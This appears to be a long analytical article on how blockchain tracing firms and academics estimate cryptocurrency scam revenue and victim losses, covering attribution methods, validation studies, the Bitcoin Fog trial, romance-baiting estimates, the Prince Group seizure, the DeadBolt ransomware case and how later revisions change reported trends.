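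Relying on complaints also makes it harder to compare years. If more people hear of Chainabuse, they will report more addresses, and the total will rise even if scammers earn no more. TRM's figure fell from $38 billion in 2024 to $35 billion, but the firm warns against reading this as a real decline, because victims often take weeks or months to come forward.

### Evidentiary attributions and Signals at Chainalysis

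Chainalysis used to count only addresses that it could document as belonging to a particular illicit entity. It calls these documented labels evidentiary attributions. In 2024 it also began counting suspected activity for certain types of crime, using a dataset called Signals. Signals applies heuristics to on-chain data to suggest a category for an unknown address or cluster, and gives each suggestion a confidence level from "likely" to "almost certain".

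An address that nobody has complained about might receive hundreds of payments of a few thousand dollars from US exchanges, never pay any of the senders back, and forward everything within a day to an address that three known scams also use. An analyst might reasonably label it a suspected scam, and would usually be right. But an unlicensed gambling site or an informal money-transfer business could look much the same if it shared a launderer with the scams. Labelling addresses by their payment patterns also works best on scams that resemble the ones analysts already know.

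Chainalysis first estimated illicit volume for 2023 at $24.2 billion. A year later, with Signals included, its estimate was $46.1 billion. The firm attributes much of the increase to organisations such as the vendors on Huione's marketplace, but its 2025 report gives no separate figure for Signals, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the extra $21.9 billion came from documents and how much from inference.

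Chainalysis still calls its totals lower-bound estimates. That was safe when nearly all the errors were omissions, but the totals can now also include payments wrongly counted as criminal. Let E be the money that reached documented addresses, S the money that reached suspected ones, and q the share of S that went to criminals. The published total, E + S, includes (1 − q) × S that didn't go to criminals, so it is a lower bound only if the criminal payments the firm missed exceed that amount.

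If $10 billion is documented, $4 billion is suspected and q is 80%, the overcount is $0.8 billion. Missed payments probably far exceed that, so the total for scams is probably still too low. The confidence levels would help a reader estimate q if Chainalysis published how much money falls under each one and how often its "likely" labels are right.

### Ghost Clusters

In *Ghost Clusters*, Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025) compared Chainalysis's labels with records that police had seized from three illicit services, the mixer BestMixer and the dark-web markets Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. The researchers first interviewed front-line investigators to learn how they use tracing software. They then chose to compare the two sources on the overlap between their sets of addresses, the flows of money, and the roles that addresses played in each service.

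Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, gives the results for each service:

| Seized service | Share of its addresses that Chainalysis had identified | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| BestMixer | 25% | 0.01% |
| Hansa Market | 79% | 0.15% |
| Wall Street Market | 95% | 0.11% |

If Hansa had used 10,000 addresses, Chainalysis would have found about 7,900 of them. If the false-positive rate is a share of the addresses in the tool, as Marrinan reads it, only about 12 of the addresses that Chainalysis assigned to Hansa would belong to somebody else. That precision is far higher than the 0.36 that Müller and colleagues measured for the multi-input rule alone on legal companies. The two tests covered different kinds of service, but the gap also suggests that the commercial product uses much more than that rule.

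These hit rates count addresses, but a revenue estimate needs the dollars those addresses received. Lubbertsen and colleagues found that coverage depends heavily on whether the firm has identified certain key addresses, so a quarter of a mixer's addresses might account for most of its money or hardly any. They also found that coverage changed over time and that the results were hard to generalise once they added a second tracing firm, so TRM Labs or any other firm may score differently.

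MEXC's *Hazy Transparency* (2026), a repost of a column by contributors to a court brief against the tools, raises the more basic objection that the test was "in-sample". Police had caught all three services long before, and the tracing firms knew about them and may have used them to develop their methods. The scores could therefore be better than they would be for a service that nobody has investigated. This is a fair point, though the BestMixer result suggests that Chainalysis hadn't simply copied in the seized list, or it would have found far more than 25%. The 95% for Wall Street Market is harder to interpret.

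The critics ran their own test, which is less convincing. They took transactions from ten Tornado Cash pools on Ethereum, rewrote them as Bitcoin CoinJoins and applied the multi-input rule. In every pool, at least 7% of the results were false positives and at least 18% were false negatives, and in four pools both rates exceeded 50%. But analysts already know that CoinJoins break the rule, and try to exclude them. The column calls the test "particularly brutal". The test shows what happens when an analyst fails to recognise a mixer, but gives little information about how often Chainalysis's labels are wrong.

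### The Sterlingov ruling

A US court had considered the same software a year earlier. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that allegedly laundered $400 million. Two of their experts, one from the FBI and one from Chainalysis, relied on Chainalysis's Reactor software to group and attribute addresses. The defence asked Judge Randolph Moss to exclude the evidence. Under the *Daubert* test, named after a Supreme Court decision, a US judge must check that an expert's methods are reliable before a jury hears about them.

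In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), Moss set out the defence's main objections, which were that Reactor was "junk science", had not been peer reviewed and had no known error rate. Fortune (2024) reports that the defence also called on Jonelle Still of CipherTrace, a rival tracing firm, who described Chainalysis's attributions as "unverifiable" and the investigation as "massively incomplete", and said that no standards body oversees the industry.

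The defence also wanted an expert to examine Reactor's source code. Chainalysis (2023) responded by proposing a protective order for the code and, at the court's urging, supplied a more detailed account of its behavioural heuristics. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the court later let the defence lawyers see this material but kept it from Sterlingov.

Moss accepted the defence's points that some of the heuristics had not been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis did not collect an error rate in one place. He admitted the evidence anyway because he found substantial support for the software being "highly reliable" and, if anything, conservative. He also noted that anyone with enough time could check a particular cluster against the public ledger by hand. The evidence had to be more likely than not to meet the rule's requirements, and the defence could still challenge it before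 the jury. *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (Money Laundering News, 2024) reports that the jury convicted.

The pencil-and-paper argument is strongest for multi-input links on Bitcoin, where anyone can see which addresses a transaction spent from. It is weaker for the real-world name attached to a cluster, which rests on the firm's private evidence. *Ghost Clusters* has since supplied some of the error rates that were missing in 2024, and its finding of almost no false positives supports Moss's view that the software is conservative. But conservative software is much better suited to a trial than to estimating totals, because a prosecutor can do without three quarters of a mixer's addresses if the remaining quarter leads to the operator. An estimate of the mixer's business that missed that many could be badly wrong.

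### How far the tests apply to scams

Scam networks are probably harder to label than the three seized services. The two markets were single organisations with their own systems for handling customers' bitcoin, so the multi-input rule can link many of their addresses, but it doesn't work for the stablecoins that scammers now prefer. TRM Labs also observes that large scam organisations respond to enforcement by changing wallets and intermediaries, so lists of known addresses go out of date quickly.

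The boundary of a scam can also be unclear. A market's server lists the addresses that the market used, but even a complete set of phones seized from a romance-baiting compound might not show whether a consolidation address belonged to the scammers or to their launderer. Police have seized a lot of material from scam compounds, but it would provide the kind of ground truth that Lubbertsen and colleagues used only if someone had kept an orderly list of addresses.

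Marrinan argues that tracing firms report only what they can prove to a standard of 99% or more, so their totals are minimums. That is a fair reading of *Ghost Clusters*, which found under 0.5% false positives for all three services. But the argument doesn't fit TRM's $12 billion in complaints or the "likely" end of Signals, and a false-positive rate for dark-web markets can't be used to estimate the error in either.

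A tracing firm could run a better test without a seized server. It could draw 100 addresses from its scam list, choosing each with probability proportional to the money it received. At the firm's request, the exchanges that sent the money could then ask their customers what the payments were for. Because the sample is weighted by money, the share of confirmed scam addresses would estimate the share of dollars that the firm had labelled correctly. If 80 of the 100 turned out to be scams, the estimate would be 80%, give or take about 8 points. The firm could repeat this separately for documented labels, Signals and complaints, which would replace the guess about q with a measurement. The exchanges already have the customers' contact details, and many are clients of the tracing firms.

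## Inflow, revenue and victim loss

Even if a firm labels every scam address correctly, it still has to decide which payments to count. Inflow is the total value that a set of addresses receives, from any sender and for any reason. Revenue is what a scam receives from its victims, before costs. Profit is revenue minus expenses such as staff, software and laundering. Victim loss is what victims pay, by any method, minus any money they get back.

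Inflow is the only one of these that an analyst can read directly from a ledger. Gomez and colleagues note that the academic studies estimate revenue rather than profit, because outsiders don't know what the criminals spent. The tracing firms mostly use inflow as a stand-in for revenue. BlockSec, for instance, estimates the "illicit revenue" of each type of crime by adding up inflows to labelled addresses. TRM Labs also describes its total as revenue, but tries to exclude laundering and transfers within a single organisation.

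News reports then tend to turn inflow into loss. TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* describes roughly $35 billion "sent to fraud schemes" in 2025, which a CryptoRank headline changed to $35 billion "lost". *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, by Griffin and Mei (2024), two academics at the University of Texas at Austin, reported that romance-baiting networks had moved at least $75.3 billion into suspicious accounts at exchanges. The headline in Fortune (2024) had the scammers "nab" the money, and Time wrote that they had "likely stolen more than $75 billion from victims". *More on Pig Butchering* (2024), on DSHR's Blog, objected that the paper doesn't say this.

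### One scam, three totals

Suppose the victims of a scam send $10,000 in stablecoins to an address, S. To build trust, the scammers let them withdraw $1,500, which the victims then send back to S. The scammers move the $10,000 to a consolidation address, T, which a tracing firm has labelled as belonging to a different scam. The victims also pay $5,000 by bank transfer.

| What the analyst counts | Calculation | Total |
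|---|---|---|
| Everything that labelled addresses received | $10,000 + $1,500 + $10,000 | $21,500 |
| Everything that victims sent to S | $10,000 + $1,500 | $11,500 |
| What victims sent to S, minus what they got back | $11,500 − $1,500 | $10,000 |
| *For comparison: what victims lost* | $10,000 + $5,000 | $15,000 |

The scam's revenue, including the bank transfers, is $16,500, because the $1,500 arrived twice. The fake withdrawal is a cost. If the scammers also spent $4,000 on staff and laundering, their profit is $11,000.

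The most careful on-chain total, $10,000, is further from the true loss than the cruder $11,500, but only because the cruder total counts $1,500 twice, which happens to offset some of the missing bank transfers. An analyst should still use $10,000, which is exactly right for the part of the loss that went through the ledger, and look for the bank payments elsewhere. Victims can also lose money that no scammer receives, such as penalties for withdrawing retirement savings early and interest on loans.

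Fake withdrawals probably make less difference in practice than in this example. In the latest version of their study, Griffin and Mei traced money from reported scam addresses to more than 73,000 exchange deposit addresses that each received less than $10,000, and $102 million in total. About $3.2 billion had entered the reported addresses from exchanges. Even if all these small payments were fake withdrawals, the scammers would have returned only about 3% of what came in.

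### Filters against overcounting

The $10,000 that moved from S to T is an internal transfer. Analysts usually remove such transfers by ignoring any deposit whose sender is also on the list of scam addresses. They have to apply this rule across all scams at once, because adding up separate totals for each scam would count the $10,000 under both labels.

On Bitcoin, double counting can happen at a single address. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a person who holds 2 bitcoins at one address, pays 1 to a friend and takes the change back at the same address. The address has received 3 bitcoins in total, though only 2 came from anyone else.

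The filter's effect depends on how much the criminals move their money around. For the CryptoLocker ransomware, it lowered the estimates from two seed addresses by less than 2%. Across the six types of crime that Gomez and colleagues compared, it removed 44% of deposits and about three quarters of the bitcoin.

The filter fails when an address in the middle is missing from the list. If the scammers send the $10,000 from S to an unlabelled address and from there to T, it looks like new money when it arrives. Swaps cause the same problem, because a scammer can send ether, Ethereum's own coin, to a decentralised exchange, which is a program that trades one coin for another, and receive stablecoins from the program's address. TRM Labs says it excludes some of these swaps. Swaps may be a large part of the activity in romance baiting. The Ethereum addresses that victims reported to Griffin and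 Mei's sources received $8.3 billion in total, of which $3.2 billion came from exchanges. The researchers think that much of the difference may be the same money passing through the addresses again.

Some deposits are the operators' own money, such as the ether they send to their other addresses for fees. In one victim's case, Griffin and Mei found a single address that appeared to supply this ether. These amounts are small, but an operator might also pay into their own scheme to make it look busy. Danny Huang's team considered counting only deposits from exchanges, where most victims buy their coins, but decided against it because their list of exchange addresses might have been incomplete, which would have excluded real victims' payments. Filtering by amount can also exclude real payments. In another study, 13 of 20 ransomware families had no payments in the expected ranges, so the researchers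 couldn't produce estimates for them.

Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money, need a different correction. Suppose 100 people each put in $1,000, and the operator pays 40 of them $2,000 each before disappearing. The inflow is $100,000, and the operator keeps $20,000. The 40 who were paid gained $40,000 in total, while the other 60 lost $60,000. An analyst who subtracts all the payouts from the inflow gets $20,000, which is what the operator kept but only a third of what the 60 lost. To get $60,000, the analyst has to match each investor's deposits with their payouts, which is difficult if people deposit from an exchange and withdraw to their own wallet. A payout can also look like a transfer between the operator's own addresses.

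None of the filters that Gomez and colleagues list subtracts payouts to investors, so their total of $5.0 million for Ponzi schemes is the amount people paid in. Payouts could also make a large difference to the firms' figures, because Chainalysis, in the chapter that Asia Times republished, names high-yield investment programmes, which are often Ponzi schemes, as one of the two largest types of scam by volume in 2025.

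### The price on the day of payment

After removing deposits that don't belong in the total, an analyst still has to convert the rest into dollars. The price on the day of payment shows roughly what the victim lost, assuming they bought the coins shortly before sending them. The price on the day the scammer sold the coins shows what the scammer made. Today's price shows what the coins would fetch if police seized them now, but it is a poor measure of the victim's loss or the scammer's revenue.

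The price used to convert bitcoin to dollars can reverse a ranking. Gomez and colleagues compare two ransomware groups, Locky and DarkSide. Locky collected 15,397 bitcoins, mostly in 2016 and early 2017, and DarkSide collected 159 in the first half of 2021. At the prices on the days of payment, DarkSide received more, $9.1 million against Locky's $7.8 million. At $60,459 per bitcoin, the price that Basis Desk's *DOJ Forfeits $674K in Crypto Fraud Seizure* (2026) displayed on 26 November 2026, Locky's bitcoins would be worth about $931 million and DarkSide's about $9.6 million, which would make it look as if Locky did almost 100 times as much damage.

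A British court has faced the same question. London police recovered 61,000 bitcoins from Zhimin Qian, who ran an investment fraud in China that had more than 128,000 victims between 2014 and 2017. The coins were worth around £5 billion when Qian was sentenced in 2025, and around 16,000 of the victims have been trying to recover money. According to U.Today's *UK Court Drops Key Ruling in Massive 61,000-Bitcoin Case*, a High Court ruling in October 2026 means they may get back only what they invested, plus interest. That corresponds to valuing the loss on the day of payment.

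Stablecoins mostly avoid the problem, so it matters less for recent scams than for older ones. It still arises whenever someone quotes the value of a seizure, as in the Prince Group case below.

### Griffin and Mei's $27.8 billion

The best-known academic estimate for romance baiting is several times larger than Chainalysis's first total for all scams in 2023. Griffin and Mei's first version covered January 2020 to February 2024 and started from 4,728 reported addresses. The latest version starts from 9,899 and runs to the end of 2024. It works in four steps:

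1. Collect the seeds. The addresses came from message boards, scam-reporting websites, individual victims and a list that the United States Institute of Peace had gathered. The researchers also trained a language model to pick out romance scams among reports that people had filed under "Other", which added 590 victim accounts. They dropped inactive addresses and anything that looked like an exchange or another service. The estimate itself covers Ethereum, where 4,512 of the seeds were.

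2. Follow the money forward, for up to five transfers, until it reaches an account at an exchange. When scam money mixes with other money at an address, the researchers assume that whatever came in first goes out first. They stop early if the trail reaches an address with more than 2,000 transactions, since that probably belongs to a business. The first pass traced $4.4 billion to exchanges.

3. Keep the deposit addresses that received more than $100,000, on the view that scammers rarely send that much to a victim. After further passes, which picked up the trail after swaps and brought in money that had started on Bitcoin, there were 4,479 of these. Griffin and Mei then counted everything the 4,479 had received over the period, which came to $31.3 billion.

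4. Look for more deposit addresses with the same owners. If a wallet pays into one of the 4,479 and also into another deposit address, the researchers infer that one customer owns both and add everything that the other one received. They ignore links below $100,000. This raised the total to $94.6 billion over five years, or an average of $27.8 billion a year for 2021 to 2023. They leave 2024 out of the average because victims' reports arrive late.

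Chainalysis's total was $4.6 billion. Griffin and Mei think the firm mostly counted money sent to previously reported addresses. Their own data suggest that this makes a large difference, since the reported addresses alone received about $3.2 billion from exchanges and their final total is about 30 times that. Chainalysis measured money near the point where victims pay, while Griffin and Mei measured it where scammers cash out. DSHR's Blog defends the larger number on similar grounds, arguing that the researchers could see much more of the network than earlier studies could.

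Seeing more of the network helps because most victims never report an address. But money measured at the exit may belong to somebody else, a problem that Chainalysis's approach mostly avoids. If a launderer's Binance account received $200,000 from a traced romance-baiting scam and $50 million from other customers, it would pass the $100,000 threshold and the whole $50.2 million would go into the total. The fourth step could then add more of other people's money, because a wallet that pays into two deposit addresses may belong to a broker paying two clients rather than to someone who owns both addresses.

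Griffin and Mei accept that their total may be too high, for three reasons. A deposit address may belong to a service provider and so receive other people's money. The networks also handle money from other crimes, and the researchers found ransom payments in the same flows. Finally, money is counted twice if a scammer deposits it at one exchange, withdraws it and deposits it at another.

They reply that they follow only the amount that left each scam address, instead of treating everything downstream as tainted. This is a good safeguard for deciding which deposit addresses to include, but it doesn't limit how much of each address's money is counted. They also varied their thresholds, which gave a range of $16.9 billion to $33.8 billion a year. Raising the minimum size of a deposit address from $100,000 to $250,000 brought the estimate down to about $17 billion, while changing the number of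 transfers they followed made less difference. But every version counts everything that the chosen addresses received, so you can't tell from the range how much of it came from romance baiting.

They also checked directly for contamination by looking for 27,868 Ethereum addresses that people had reported for other scams, such as phishing. Only 648 of these (2.3%) were among the 1.18 million addresses in their network. This is decent evidence that the tracing mostly avoided other scams. It is weaker evidence about gambling or informal money transfer, because customers of those businesses have no reason to report them to a scam website.

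Finally, the largest deposit addresses were each connected to several victim reports, which makes it less likely that they were included by accident. But a busy launderer would also be connected to several victims. More than 99% of the addresses in the network link up with each other, and Griffin and Mei think the most likely explanation is that several criminal groups use the same services. If they're right, shared launderers should be common at the end of the trail, and counting everything their accounts receive distorts the estimate most.

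The total might also be too low, because the researchers didn't trace money on Tron, they stopped at large addresses they couldn't identify, and their seed addresses are probably a small share of those that scammers use. They called their estimate a likely lower bound in 2024, but in the later version they write that the total could be too high or too low, and that in their personal opinion undercounting is more likely. The paper discloses that Griffin owns Integra FEC, a consulting firm whose tracing tools the study used.

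Another figure in the study is much closer to victim loss. Griffin and Mei traced funds backwards from the deposit addresses and added up the payments under $500,000 that entered the network from Coinbase, Crypto.com, Kraken, Gemini and FTX. These came to $5.6 billion a year for 2021 to 2023, in about 450,000 payments a year. This total involves much less double counting because it measures money entering the network, and scammers seldom cash out through these exchanges. Griffin and Mei regard it as a lower bound on what victims who used the five exchanges lost. That is a little too strong, since some of the senders may have been the launderers' other customers, but it is a far better basis for describing victims' losses than $27.8 billion.

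Griffin and Mei check this estimate by dividing the $5.6 billion by the 25,181 deposit addresses a year at these exchanges that received what looked like fake withdrawals. The result is about $224,000 per address, close to the average loss of $210,760 in a survey of 550 victims. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because it assumes that every victim received a fake withdrawal at exactly one address, and Griffin and Mei describe their count of such addresses as a lower bound. If there were twice as many victims, the average would halve.

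A second check multiplies the survey's average loss by the 220,000 to 500,000 people thought to work in scam compounds, which gives $46 billion to $105 billion a year if each worker defrauds one person a year. Using the survey's median loss of $100,000 instead gives $22 billion to $50 billion. The number of victims per worker is unknown, so the check is weak evidence for any particular total, and the researchers call it only illustrative.

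### The Prince Group bitcoin

In October 2025 US prosecutors announced that they were seeking to keep 127,271 bitcoins, already in US custody, that they linked to the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. The coins were then worth about $15 billion. That value is a poor measure of the group's scams, although Chainalysis describes the case as an action against more than $15 billion in "illicit proceeds linked to scam activity". It is more than the $14 billion the firm has found so far for all crypto scams worldwide in 2025.

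The seizure reflects the amount held at one moment, while revenue and loss build up over time. Prosecutors say the chairman, Chen Zhi, had run the group since about 2015. According to the Justice Department's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, some proceeds were spent on yachts, private jets, a Picasso and bribes, and others sat in bank accounts and at exchanges. None of that money is in the 127,271 bitcoins, which is one reason the seizure could be much smaller than the group's revenue.

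Mining could make the gap between the coins' value and the victims' losses much larger. COIN360 traces the coins to LuBian, a mining business, and prosecutors say that money stolen from victims paid for the group's mining. Chen allegedly boasted that "the profit is considerable because there is no cost". If the group took $1 million from victims, spent it on machines and electricity, and mined 100 bitcoins when the price was $10,000, the victims would have lost $1 million. The coins, which never belonged to the victims, would have been worth about $11.8 million in October 2025.

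The dollar figure also depends heavily on the date used to price the bitcoins, although the victims' losses stay the same. COIN360 reports that 127,426 bitcoins left LuBian's wallets in 2020, when they were worth $3.5 billion. At the November 2026 price, the 127,271 that the US holds would be worth about $7.7 billion, roughly half of what prosecutors announced 13 months earlier.

The law doesn't require the two to match. Prosecutors describe the coins as "proceeds and instrumentalities" of fraud and money laundering, and an instrumentality is property used to commit a crime, whether or not a victim paid for it. The claim is still an allegation, and there may never be an American trial to test it because Chen went to China in January 2026.

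The case may yet produce a good estimate of revenue from a different source. Prosecutors say Chen kept records for each compound, including ledgers of profits and notes on which scams ran from which rooms. If the records list payments from victims, an analyst could add them up and compare the total with what tracing firms found at the group's addresses.

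## How much of the fraud the tracing misses

A scam's coverage is the share of its true receipts that the known addresses capture. If police seized a scam compound's own record of victims' payments, an analyst could calculate coverage by dividing the traced total by the total in that record. Analysts can almost never do this for scams, so the tracing firms usually warn that the real figure is higher without estimating how much higher.

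For three reasons, a traced total can be lower than what victims paid. Some scam addresses are still unidentified. Some victims pay in cryptocurrency on a ledger that the firm doesn't count. Others pay by bank transfer, card or cash, and their money may never become cryptocurrency.

Suppose victims lose $100 million, of which $60 million is in cryptocurrency and $54 million is on ledgers that the firm covers. If the firm knows the addresses that received 40% of that $54 million, it reports $21.6 million. Labelling every remaining address would raise the total to $54 million but would still miss the other $46 million.

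### What the firms leave out

TRM Labs counts five ledgers but not Solana, although Chainalysis lists Solana, Ethereum and Tron as ledgers on which scams have grown. Neither firm's total covers Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom. This gap probably matters more for drug markets than for romance baiting, since scammers want victims to use coins that are easy to buy.

TRM also excludes some payments from its total for illicit activity, including laundering and payments to unattributed addresses. Laundered money was already counted when it first reached the criminals, but excluding unattributed addresses misses some fraud, because some of them belong to scams that TRM doesn't know about. TRM says it sometimes estimates an upper limit for such payments, but its chapter on scams doesn't give one.

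The last exclusion is crime that begins in ordinary money, which criminals later convert to cryptocurrency. If a victim sends $5,000 to a money mule's bank account and the mule buys stablecoins with it, the coins appear on the ledger, but the purchase looks like any other. TRM says estimating these flows would require records from exchanges and the government agencies that collect reports of suspicious transactions.

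The fake toll-payment texts that many Americans received in 2025 show how much fraud on-chain tracing can miss. According to the Chainalysis chapter that Asia Times republished, Google alleges in a lawsuit that the scheme took $1 billion from more than a million people over three years. A researcher quoted in the chapter says scammers use such texts to load victims' credit cards onto phones, which hired shoppers then use to buy luxury goods for resale. Lighthouse, the vendor that supplied the phishing software, received about $1.5 million in cryptocurrency over three years. An analyst who knew every Lighthouse address would see only this income, equal to 0.15% of the alleged theft, and not the victims' payments.

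Scammers can also deliberately avoid tracing. Chainalysis reported in 2025 that some fake-job scammers had switched from cryptocurrency to other payment services. Others made victims ask "customer service" for a payment address instead of posting it on the website, where researchers might collect it. If these practices spread, the traced total could fall even if victims lose as much as before.

### The DeadBolt experiment

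Measuring coverage requires a nearly complete list of the payments a criminal group received. Gomez and colleagues compiled one for DeadBolt, a ransomware group that appeared in January 2022, and say theirs was the first measurement of its kind.

DeadBolt encrypted the files on internet-connected storage devices and replaced the login page with a ransom demand for 0.03 bitcoin, about $1,100 at the time, and later sometimes 0.05. Nearly every device got its own payment address. Anyone who connected to a device could see the demand, including the internet-scanning services Censys and Shodan.

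The researchers began with the conventional approach, collecting ransom notes from both scanners between December 2022 and March 2023 and extracting 4,997 payment addresses. By April 2023, only 64 of these had received anything, and only 34 had received a ransom. Multi-input clustering added nothing because the criminals hadn't spent any of the money. The resulting estimate was $63,077.

DeadBolt had an unusual way of delivering decryption keys, however. When a victim paid, the operators sent exactly 0.0000546 bitcoin to that victim's payment address and attached the key to the transaction. The criminals were therefore marking their own victims' payments on a public ledger. The researchers used this in three steps:

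1. They looked up who had sent the keys to the 64 addresses, and found that all of them came from just two senders.

2. They listed everything else that the two senders had paid out. This gave 2,481 payment addresses, of which 2,418 were new.

3. They searched 15 months of Bitcoin transactions for the same pattern. This turned up a third sender, which had released keys to another 18 addresses.

The new total was $2.47 million, 39 times the conventional estimate.

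A Dutch police operation provides a good check on whether the list is complete. In October 2022, while the Bitcoin network was congested, the police offered ransoms with very low fees, collected 155 keys, and cancelled the payments before they went through. These victims' addresses therefore show a key but no ransom, which explains 30 of the 64 addresses above. After the second step the researchers had found 154 of these 155 addresses, and the missing one was among the 18 from the third sender. The method would still miss keys that DeadBolt had released in some other format.

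The true factor may be higher than 39. Thirty-four ransoms of at most 0.05 bitcoin total at most 1.7 bitcoins, but the conventional estimate was 2.8. That estimate included the two addresses that sent out keys, so the difference is probably money that the operators paid in themselves. The scanners had found about one in 70 of the addresses that received a ransom.

### Whether the factor carries over to scams

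Multiplying other totals by 39 would be a mistake. Chainalysis's $14 billion for 2025 would become $546 billion, while CryptoRank quotes TRM Labs as putting worldwide losses at more than $200 billion a year after allowing for victims who don't report.

Gomez and colleagues think the gap is probably larger for other criminals, because scanners found 34 paid addresses for DeadBolt, while the typical group in their data has one known address. That is a reasonable guess for ransomware that infects private computers, where scanners can't read the ransom note. It also fits romance baiting in one respect, since scammers share their addresses in private conversations.

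But it was unusually hard to get from one DeadBolt address to others, because each victim paid a different address and the money then stayed there. Romance-baiting scammers pool their money, so one teacher's complaint could lead to forty more addresses. The tracing firms also have far better sources than two internet scanners. In the tests against seized records, Chainalysis had already identified between 25% and 95% of the addresses belonging to three illicit services. Scams probably fall between those services and DeadBolt, but that range is too wide to help much in correcting a total.

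Coverage also varies by group. Of the 141 criminal groups in the 2023 study, 14 had an estimated revenue of less than $20, almost certainly because the researchers were missing most of their addresses. News reports attributed at least 90 US victims to the ransomware group DarkSide, but the researchers had only three of its addresses. Those three had still received enough to make it one of the top earners. A ranking of criminals by traced revenue therefore partly reflects how many of each group's addresses researchers have found, which is a problem for police who want to use it to decide whom to pursue.

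### How the firms' totals grow after publication

Some of the gap closes with time. When a firm identifies a new scam address, it adds the address's past payments to the totals for earlier years. The published revisions vary enormously in size:

| Estimate | First published | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, scams in 2024 | $9.9 billion | $12 billion | +21% |
| Chainalysis, all illicit activity in 2023 | $24.2 billion | $46.1 billion | +90% |
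| TRM Labs, romance baiting in 2023 | $4.4 billion | $6.0 billion | +36% |
| TRM Labs, all fraud in 2024 | $10.7 billion | $38 billion | +255% |

Chainalysis uses past revisions to project future ones. Its estimate of a given year's scam total has grown by an average of 24% by the next annual report, so it projects that its $14 billion estimate for 2025 will rise to more than $17 billion. The same method came close for 2024. It projected $12.4 billion, and a year later the firm had found $12 billion.

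The same approach did worse on illicit activity as a whole. Chainalysis expected its $40.9 billion estimate for 2024 to pass $51 billion, because its earlier estimates had grown by an average of 25%. Crypto Valley Journal's *Crypto crime explodes* (2026) reports a total of $154 billion for 2025 and a rise of 162%, which implies that the 2024 figure had reached a little under $60 billion. The 25% average includes a 90% revision for 2023, much of it due to organisations like Huione's vendors. If it is a simple average over the four years from 2020 to 2023, the other three revisions averaged only about 3%. A projection from such an average assumes either that the firm won't make another discovery the size of Huione or that such discoveries come at regular intervals.

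The $17 billion is also only what Chainalysis expects to have found by its next report. Revisions add only scams that somebody discovers, so they don't show how much will stay hidden. Most of DeadBolt's victims would probably never have appeared in a revision if the group had delivered its keys by email.

Some news coverage presents projections as counts. Garcia (2026), in *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing*, writes that scammers used cryptocurrency to steal $17 billion, though that figure is a projection. Garcia also introduces it with the toll texts, which were largely credit-card fraud.

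### TRM's figure for 2024

TRM's revision is the largest in the table, and the firm hasn't fully explained it. TRM Labs' *Category deep-dive*, an excerpt from its 2025 report, estimated payments to fraud in 2024 as "at least" $10.7 billion, down 40% from the year before. It warned that fraud figures change more than those for other crimes because victims report late. In January 2026, the firm raised the 2024 figure to $38 billion, about three and a half times the earlier estimate.

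Late reports probably explain only part of the increase in the 2024 estimate, because the definition also seems to have changed. The 2025 total includes complaints from Chainabuse, which the earlier report discussed separately from its fraud total. If complaints made up about a third of the 2024 figure, as they did in 2025, about $25 billion of the $38 billion would be verified fraud, still more than twice the first estimate.

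The firm's totals for all illicit activity support the same conclusion. For 2024, TRM Labs' *Now Live*, the announcement of its 2025 report, gave $45 billion, and the 2026 report gives $64.5 billion. Subtracting fraud leaves $34.3 billion in the first and $26.5 billion in the second, which would mean that TRM's estimate for all other crime fell by nearly $8 billion while it was adding addresses. The most likely explanation is that the $38 billion fraud figure includes complaints and the $64.5 billion total doesn't. TRM did acknowledge, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025*, that changes in its method make direct comparisons with earlier years problematic.

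TRM's estimate of 2024 payments to Ponzi and pyramid schemes barely changed between its reports. The first estimate was $4.3 billion. The 2026 report gives $6.1 billion for 2025 and a rise of 49%, which implies about $4.1 billion for 2024. Both reports count six schemes that took more than $100 million in 2024. Ponzi schemes have to advertise to survive, so analysts presumably find the big ones quickly. Romance baiting happens in private, and victims may take months to come forward, so its first estimates are much less complete. A new report will therefore tend to understate romance baiting relative to Ponzi schemes.

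Neither firm seems to have revised its scam total for 2025 since January 2026. TRM was still using $35 billion in March.

### What revisions do to trends

Chainalysis's figures support three different growth rates for scams between 2024 and 2025:

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate with first estimate | $9.9 billion | $14 billion | 41% |
| Revised estimate with first estimate | $12 billion | $14 billion | 17% |
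| Revised estimate with projection | $12 billion | $17 billion | 42% |

PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* uses the middle figure in its headline. That figure is the least useful because Chainalysis had an extra year to find the 2024 scams, so the comparison understates growth. Tom's Hardware miscalculated the rise from $9.9 billion to $14 billion as 34%.

Comparing first estimates is fairer, since both years get about the same time for addresses to surface. The projection raises the 2025 figure by 24%, and the 2024 figure had already risen by 21%. These two adjustments nearly cancel, so the projection gives almost the same answer as the first estimates but doesn't independently confirm it.

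Even the 41% is reliable only if Chainalysis was equally good at finding scams in both years. The firm had bought Alterya, a fraud-detection company, by early 2025, and said it expected the new data to make its totals more complete. If its first estimates captured 40% of the true total for 2024 and 50% for 2025, measured growth of 41% would mean true growth of only 13%. Nobody outside the firm can tell how much of the rise came from more fraud and how much from better detection with Alterya's data.

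Comparing a revised estimate for one year with a first estimate for the next can also exaggerate a decline. TRM Labs first estimated that romance baiting took in $2.5 billion in 2024, which it described as a possible 58% drop from its revised 2023 figure of $6.0 billion. Against the original 2023 figure of $4.4 billion, the drop is 43%. TRM attributed the decline partly to law enforcement, including more frequent freezes of USDT, and partly to public awareness. It also cited late reporting, and thought fraud had fallen much less than its data showed. Its later estimate of $38 billion makes it doubtful that fraud fell at all in 2024. The first estimates were therefore a poor basis for judging whether freezing stablecoins works, because the apparent drop mostly reflected delays in victims' reports.

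### When a total is a lower bound

Both firms describe their totals as minimums, and TRM calls its illicit total a "floor". Each total is a minimum only if the payments the firm misses add up to more than the money it counts by mistake. The smaller the share of illicit payments a firm catches, the more it can count by mistake before its total stops being a minimum.

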